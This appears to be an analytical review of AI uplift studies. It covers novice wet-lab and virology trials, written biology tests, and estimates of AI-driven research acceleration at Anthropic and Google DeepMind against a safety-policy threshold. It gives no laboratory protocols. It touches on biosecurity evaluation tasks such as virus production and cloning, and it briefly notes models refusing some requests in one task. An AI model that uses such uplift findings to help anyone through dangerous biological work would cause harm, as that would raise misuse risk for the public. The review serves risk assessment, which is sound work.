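Active Site planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 150 participants would have given 90% power. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%. Everyone underestimated how hard cloning and virus production would be. Active Site had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did.

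With so few successes, the trial had roughly 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.4%. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a gain of that size.

This is a floor effect. When nearly everyone fails with or without help, the success rate doesn't measure how much further people got with help. Suppose AI raises the proportion of people who get halfway through a project from 30% to 50%, but only a tenth of those who get halfway finish. With 76 people in each group, about 23 would get halfway without AI and 38 with it, while about two would finish without AI and four with it. A trial of this size would usually detect the difference at the halfway point but rarely the difference at the end.

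Hong and colleagues measured progress within tasks by dividing every task except pipetting into steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. These results are not independent, because the same people did all the tasks and nobody could reach a later step of a task without completing the earlier ones, so an early lead carried forward. A regression that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Even 96% is only about as strong as a one-sided p-value of 0.04, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

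Early progress also may not lead to success. People with AI sent in their first request for cloning materials sooner than people without it, but they were no quicker to request the right materials, and slightly fewer of them finished the task. The intermediate milestones that Active Site registered before the trial, one per task, are a stricter test of progress. The AI group did better on the milestones for cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%), and the groups were level at 13% for virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

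The order of the tasks further complicates the comparison. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, which 53 people with AI and 42 without it did. Of these, 26% succeeded at virus production with AI and 21% without. So about half of the AI group's 1.5-fold advantage in virus production came from more people getting to attempt it. The 26% and 21% are not a fair measure of AI's effect either, because AI may have changed who got through cell culture.

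Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model that partially pools the estimates and allows for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and five tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies from task to task.

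The upper limit is the most useful part for risk assessment. It makes an average gain of more than about 2.6-fold unlikely for novices like these with mid-2025 models, although a few individuals could still have gained much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

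### Leaving out people who missed sessions

Active Site's main analysis included every participant and counted those who left early as failures. A second planned analysis included only participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. In that analysis, 51 of 64 people (79.7%) succeeded at cell culture with AI, compared with 40 of 64 (62.5%) without it. The one-sided p-value was 0.025, down from 0.059 in the main analysis.

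Subtracting these figures from the full results shows that the second analysis dropped 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, and that only two of the people dropped from each group had succeeded. Because most of them failed with or without AI, leaving them out widened the gap between the groups from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points. The standard error barely changed, because losing 25 people made the estimate less precise but the success rates moved further from 50%, which reduced chance variation.

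The new comparison is less secure because access to AI could affect attendance. Someone who is failing without AI may give up, while a similar person with AI may keep coming because the model keeps offering suggestions. The analysis would then exclude a failure from the internet group but keep one in the AI group, which would hide some of AI's benefit. If AI instead led frustrated people to quit, the bias would run the other way. The similar numbers of exclusions are mildly reassuring, but they don't show that the same kinds of people left each group.

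The result is also fragile. If three of the excluded people who failed with AI had attended just enough sessions to be included, the p-value would have been about 0.07. The researchers also tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, and a p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. The analysis of all participants is the better guide to whether AI caused the difference, though a risk assessor may well care most about people who persist for eight weeks.

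### Who gained, and whether heavier use helped

Hong and colleagues tested for effect modifiers only in the cell culture task, which had 95 successes and 58 failures. In each of the other tasks they considered, between 13 and 26 people succeeded across both groups, too few to divide further.

The table shows how AI's odds ratio for success changed with each additional standard deviation of a trait. A value of 1 means AI helped people equally whatever their level of the trait, and a value below 1 means people with more of the trait gained less.

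| Trait | Multiplies AI's odds ratio by | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Non-verbal reasoning score | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |

None of these results is statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to show that the traits don't matter. Reaching 80% power would have required AI's odds ratio to change by a factor of about 2.7 with each standard deviation of biology experience, or about sevenfold between people one standard deviation below average and people one above.

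AI raised the odds of success at cell culture by a factor of about 1.8 overall. If the estimate for AI experience is accurate, AI roughly tripled the odds for people one standard deviation below average in AI experience and did almost nothing for those one standard deviation above. People who blame poor results on inexperience with AI would expect the opposite. Most of the pattern comes from the internet group, where people with more AI experience tended to do better even though they couldn't use AI. AI experience may therefore partly reflect something else, such as general technical confidence.

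Active Site also recruited people with similar biology experience and reasoning ability. About 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the trial could compare complete beginners with people who had slightly more experience, but not with trained biologists. Reasoning scores averaged 115, compared with 100 in the general population, and varied less than usual.

Another weakness of the reasoning test is that participants took it at the end of the study, and only 127 did so. Eight weeks with or without AI could have affected their scores or motivation, and most people who left early did not take it. The two groups' average scores were within about a point of each other, so there is no sign of a large problem.

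People with higher reasoning scores did better at cell culture whether or not they had AI. Each standard deviation increase in score multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 in the internet group (p = 0.020) and by 1.84 in the AI group (p = 0.075). The association was almost the same size in both groups but was statistically significant only in the internet group.

Active Site specified the analyses of biology experience, AI experience and reasoning in a plan registered after the trial began but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. It added the analyses of AI use and YouTube searches later. AI's effect did not clearly vary with the number of YouTube searches, but people chose how much to search after the trial had started, so the number of searches was not a proper effect modifier.

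AI use ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million per person over the eight weeks. Within the AI group, each additional standard deviation of tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. About 69% of the group succeeded. For someone with that chance of success, an extra standard deviation of use would correspond to a 75% chance, but the interval runs from 61% to 86%.

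In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who used AI more did somewhat better, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. It therefore doesn't support the paper's claims that these participants "did not perform better" and that this argues against a simple dose-response relationship. Even a precise estimate would not have measured the effect of using AI more, since participants chose their own usage. The same objections apply to the finding that the number of images participants uploaded didn't predict success (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52).

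### Novices answering questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on written and programming problems. They gave novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, with either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

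Novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions. Experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have taken longer.

The design has weaknesses that the narrow interval doesn't reflect. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but what they learned from a model on one task could have helped them on the next task without it. The programming tasks went to 47 people with technical backgrounds, most of whom did only one task, either with or without AI. Participants answering the written questions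 were mostly paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave those working without AI little reason to persist with a question they found baffling.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices who could use them. On another set of laboratory questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. About 83% of the novices with AI tried to check its answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to score higher.

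Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, was an exception because novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more to a model's performance on open-ended problems. But a few participants found some of its questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early. Leaked answers could explain some of the novices' advantage.

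AI gave no advantage on a long virology problem, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. This result is therefore weak evidence about AI's usefulness for long problems in general.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

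*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller laboratory study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, an older model than most of those in Active Site's trial. Everyone attempted the same three-day procedure and could try again if they failed.

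On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five using the internet without AI. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and a final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the first-attempt gap would occur about 26% of the time. With groups this small, the AI group would have needed four more successes than the internet group to reach statistical significance. Staff also briefly helped anyone who was stuck, which probably made the groups more alike and raised the success rate without AI.

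Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that very few people should be able to complete a good test task without AI, because otherwise AI has little room to help. Active Site's core tasks met that condition, but the trial still revealed little because very few people could complete them with AI either. A more useful suggestion is to divide the work into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Everyone then contributes data on every segment, which avoids the problem Active Site had with virus production.

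They also argue that such studies should describe how people use AI instead of testing whether an overall effect exists. In their preliminary work, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. But observations of ten people can't show how often such errors matter, or whether AI's help outweighs them.

### Why laboratory gains were smaller

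The age of the models can't explain why novices gained more at a computer than in the laboratory. The studies by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The choice of measure explains part of the contrast. The gains were similar in percentage points, with accuracy on the written questions rising by about 12 points and success at cell culture by 13.6. The odds ratios differ more, at 4.16 for the written questions and only about 1.8 for cell culture, mainly because so few novices could answer the written questions without AI. However, the result for the written questions is much more precise, and AI's estimated benefit was smaller on Active Site's other tasks.

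The type of task probably matters more. A model can answer a written question by itself, so a novice only has to recognise and pass on the answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem to the model. Participants in both of Active Site's groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see how things were done. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

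Physical skill is only a partial explanation. Cell culture relies heavily on careful handling and judging cells by eye, yet 55% of novices succeeded at it without AI. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, although their planning figures assumed 53%. Far fewer novices succeeded at cloning, which begins with decisions made at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' decisions using their notebooks and conversations with the models. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials for cloning but only 12 succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination,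 and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

The 41% success rate is probably too high for the group as a whole, because some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the lab work anyway, and people who choose well may also be better at lab work. Under the optimistic assumption that all 60 had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have been 32% instead of 16%, compared with 18% in the internet group. Better advice could therefore have turned a null result into a substantial gain without any improvement in physical skill.

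Users' failure to make full use of the models also contributed. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors points out that the trial measured the models' ability combined with the participants' skill at using them, and so may understate what the models could do in practice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although this count leaves out images sent to Claude. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did worse than the models alone.

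Better prompts wouldn't have solved every problem for Active Site's participants, because the models often gave wrong answers about cloning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond much better to badly written prompts. If so, a novice now needs less skill to get good advice, and the 2025 trial probably understates the help available today. Rodriguez and colleagues tested what models recommend, so it is unknown how much of the better advice would lead to finished laboratory work. In November 2026, they still described uplift trials with more advanced models as future work.

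### Newer trials on paper

Recent trials have again asked participants to write plans. Gupta and colleagues, whose criteria for judging uplift appeared earlier, tested a pre-release Amazon model in a study published in July 2026. In the biology part, 49 non-experts wrote a plan with AI and 90 wrote one with a search engine. Half of those 90 later revised their plans with AI. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

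The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, was at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. No measure in biology met this standard.

That result is compatible with a moderate benefit. With 49 new plans compared with 90, the test had 80% power only for a difference of about half a standard deviation, and less power after the correction. A model that greatly helped people start a plan but didn't help them revise one would also fail the test. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement in the revised plans could have come from having a second session. Experts rated the model's instructions as at least expert level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology cases, so good instructions did not reliably produce much better plans.

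Trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, includes a trial in which people with doctoral-level training wrote protocols. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but assessors considered none of the protocols fully workable. Experts can spot bad suggestions that novices would follow, and they already have much of the physical skill needed to carry out good ones. Active Site's trial admitted only novices, so it could not test whether these advantages make AI more useful in the laboratory.

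## Estimates of research speed-up inside AI companies

AI companies and outside reviewers want to know how much AI speeds up AI research, because faster research could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. A trial would require some of a company's researchers to work without AI for weeks, and METR's late-2025 trial showed that many developers refuse to do that. The available estimates come mostly from staff surveys, records of code and trends in benchmark scores.

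### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has surveyed its staff for several system cards. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the one for Mythos was a 130-person Slack poll, according to METR. One card reported a median uplift of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of over 3, according to a post quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, a discussion thread. A few very large answers can create such a gap. If nine people answer 2 and one answers 15, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.3.

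In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it asked thought the model could.

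METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Staff learned from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

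Five people initially gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it read only summaries of these exchanges. But the follow-up could not catch answers that were mistakenly low, because it covered only the high ones.

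One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a negative. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research. It also objected that the survey measured the wrong thing, because research could go much faster if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, even if no model could replace a researcher.

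### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's early-2026 survey covered 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. At the median, they reported that AI made them work 3 times as fast but produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One value question was how long it would have taken them without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

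The wording of the questions affected the answers. METR designed two of its questions to agree with each other. Someone who said they would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month. But the answers to the two questions differed noticeably.

The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting while AI was slowing them down. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their 2025 estimate may be accurate, but its similarity to the earlier self-reports is not evidence that it is.

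METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what agents seemed able to do. One person appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought the gain was in speed or volume more than value. METR couldn't judge the remaining two.

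The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is weak independent support for a large benefit, because METR had a language model estimate the salaries, some people offered more than their entire wage, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

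### Why heavier users report larger gains

People who used AI more, had used it for longer, or used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reported larger gains in value. So did people at startups. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group.

Experienced users may have improved with practice, or people who gained most may have chosen to use AI more. Heavy users may also have work better suited to AI, or may think more highly of a tool they use all day. Each of these explanations would produce the same pattern in a survey.

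If heavy users report that AI makes their work 2.4 times as valuable and light users report 1.8 times, the true figures could be 2 and 1.5, with both groups overstating them by 20%. The true figure could also be 1.5 for both groups, with light users overstating it by 20% and heavy users by 60%. Surveying more people would make the 2.4 and 1.8 more precise but wouldn't help show which explanation is right.

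The low estimates from METR's staff are just as ambiguous. The staff know about the gap between perceived and actual speed in METR's 2025 trial, so they may have corrected their estimates, or overcorrected them. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to work that suits it. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff corrected their estimates and are closer to the truth.

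Choosing between these explanations requires measuring people's work as well as asking them about it. METR's own 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that did both for the same people and the same outcome. For future surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff. Managers see more of what a team delivers, but those who approved the spending on AI may not judge its value neutrally.

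### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Records of code avoid some of the problems of self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2, meaning that AI helps as much as if researchers did all their work more than twice as fast.

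The simplest version of the argument uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard economic model of how two inputs combine:

research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work stays the same, and multiplying the amount of code by M multiplies research output by M^s, where s is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that this share was half, so multiplying code by 8 gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

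This formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. Kwa also tried the more general formula that Cunningham uses for task substitution, which lets that share change. For each elasticity of substitution, he calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code:

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
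|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because the two unknowns offset each other. If researchers shifted their time away from coding and still produced eight times the code, AI must have sped up coding enormously, which freed many hours for other work. If they shifted towards coding, a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code.

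The result is much more sensitive to the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a thorough analysis should vary it. The simple formula gives an uplift of exactly 2 with a share of one third, and 1.7 with a quarter.

AI may also speed up work on routine code more than work on high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa modelled this by assuming, for example, that a tool that speeds up routine work eightfold speeds up high-stakes work only twofold. The estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

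All these versions treat a new line of code as equivalent to an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI had inflated Anthropic's line count by Kwa's central estimate, a factor of 1.83, the true increase would be about 4.4-fold and the uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person had already reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and the models in use as it rose to 8 times did not seem much wordier than earlier ones.

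Researchers may also write code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Some people may write more code because it has become more fun. The formulas assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way advances research most, so this extra coding would be counted as valuable.

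Nate Rush, who also worked on METR's 2025 trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa was inferring too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush was also more worried about which employees the eightfold figure covers. Kwa accepts that Anthropic's research would have accelerated less if the extra code came mainly from jobs outside research.

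The eightfold figure is also a raw comparison over time. In He et al.'s study of a software company, the estimated increase in pull requests fell from 2.09-fold to 1.46-fold when they compared employees within the same month. Anthropic has not published a similar adjustment. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is therefore plausible, but the claim that uplift exceeds 2 depends on assumptions about code quality that outsiders cannot check.

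AI could also help with reading, planning and analysis, which would make Kwa's estimate too low. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output, though such reports have the weaknesses described above.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. This doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, because a researcher who has ideas twice as fast still needs computing power to test them.

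Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that research speed is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 for every researcher speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. These exponents are rough guesses, and the required uplift depends heavily on them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from an observed doubling in the rate of progress of a company's models. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If better methods normally supply between half and two thirds of the improvement, and the growth in computing power doesn't change, methods must advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra works at METR but did not take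 part in the assessment of Anthropic described below.

Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. The uplift to labour must then be the square of the speed-up in methods, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times would require an uplift of 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so the uplift needed to sustain the new pace keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates an uplift of 10 times for late 2026, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

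The agreement with staff reports is only weak support, because people may be reporting how much faster they finish tasks they would not have done without AI. The calculation also has to start from a reliable figure for overall progress. In the other direction, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and Greenblatt's exponents imply that research would be 1.66 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Small disagreements about uplift or computing power can therefore change whether a company seems to have doubled its pace.

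### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts from the company's results rather than from how much AI helps individual employees. METR had access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use for eleven weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

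The main evidence in the public version is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3.

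The confidence interval allows for chance variation around the trend but not for the choice of models, dates and benchmarks. For instance, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

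A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a new family of models adds 10 points at once midway through the year. If the year's models are evenly spaced, a straight line fitted to their scores will rise by about 30 points a year, although the underlying rate never changed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the data quite well. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but the size of the lasting acceleration depends on how much of the rise came from the jump.

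Even a precise trend would not measure individual uplift. It reflects everything that affects the models, including new staff, more hardware and work that agents do without supervision. It also comes from one company with no comparison group. Other developers would make a poor comparison group because they use AI in their research too.

Benchmarks are also a limited measure of progress. Anthropic's models score near the maximum on many of them, and METR is uncertain how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to messier work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) suggests that Anthropic's index may contain more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant capabilities of public models are becoming harder to measure.

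Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. The redacted evidence may make a stronger case than the index does, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about which was right.

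### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. The public part of its argument mostly rules out other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR's detailed reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

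Even if training compute is ruled out, an acceleration could have other causes, such as new training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up relative to a steady trend, apparently because companies had begun to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A similar discovery could speed up a company's progress even if AI contributed little to the discovery.

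*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes part of the speed-up to the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from training the final model. When AI lets researchers try more ideas, their company has a strong reason to buy more hardware to test them. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this added computing power would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

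Greenblatt's exponents show why the reduction could be so large. If AI multiplies researchers' labour by some factor, and the company expands its experimental compute by the same factor beyond its old trend, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect of labour and compute on the log scale. If other causes account for a fifth of the acceleration, AI's direct share is 55% of the remaining 80%, or 44%.

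Whether to count the extra hardware as an effect of AI depends on the purpose. If Anthropic bought it only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused the whole increase, partly through the purchase. But a government considering limits on experimental compute would need to know how much acceleration would remain without the hardware. A single percentage can't measure both effects, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much experimental compute it would have bought without those productivity gains.

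### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

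Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

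METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. An estimate of 1.97 can't rule that out, because reasonable analyses of similar data differ by much more than the 0.03 between that estimate and the threshold.

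METR's later figure of 1.9 doesn't settle the matter either, because it uses a different baseline, the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025. That rate may have been slower than the fastest sustained rate before AI helped, which would make the figure too high for judging the threshold. But AI was already helping somewhat during that period, which would make the figure too low. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

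### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

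The two companies may really differ in how much AI helps them, but they also use different indices and baselines, and Google DeepMind's finding comes from the company itself, whereas an outside team examined Anthropic. Google DeepMind's public position has also been inconsistent. In late November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

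A steady trend in a capability index is also compatible with substantial uplift. If better methods become harder to find each year, a company may need growing help from AI just to keep improving its models at the same rate. Estimating AI's effect requires knowing how fast the company would have progressed without AI, and the index doesn't show this, whether its trend is straight or bends.

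## Designs that would support risk assessment

Before a company releases a model, a risk assessor needs to know how large the model's uplift could plausibly be for the users and tasks that matter. Most trials test only whether uplift differs from zero, and a small trial will often find no significant difference even when AI helps a great deal. Researchers designing a trial to support a safety decision should start from the largest uplift the assessor could accept and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

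### Testing against a danger threshold

An ordinary significance test assumes that AI has no effect until the data contradict this. An equivalence-style test assumes that uplift is at least as large as a stated danger threshold, and the model passes only if the data contradict that. For success rates, the analyst calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit:

upper limit = success rate with AI − success rate without AI + 1.645 × standard error

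The model passes if this limit is below the threshold. A model whose true uplift is exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing, and one with greater uplift has a smaller chance. A full equivalence test would also check that AI doesn't make people much worse at the task, but a risk assessor doesn't need to rule that out.

Someone has to decide beforehand how much added risk is acceptable, because statistics can't determine that threshold. For example, if 20 people would attempt a dangerous procedure over a decade, a rise of 5 percentage points in their success rate would mean one more success on average, and the decision is whether to accept that.

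The result also depends on whether the threshold is an absolute difference or a ratio. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper limit on the increase in the core-task completion rate was roughly 5 percentage points, so the models would have passed a 10-point threshold. They would have failed if the threshold were a doubling of that rate, because the interval for the risk ratio extended to 2.62. Passing the 10-point threshold would also mean little, since hardly anyone finished with or without AI, and every model would pass if the task were impossible.

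To check whether a task is too hard to show that a model's help is harmless, researchers can give a small extra group a human expert to consult. If even the expert's help doesn't raise the success rate, the task is too hard.

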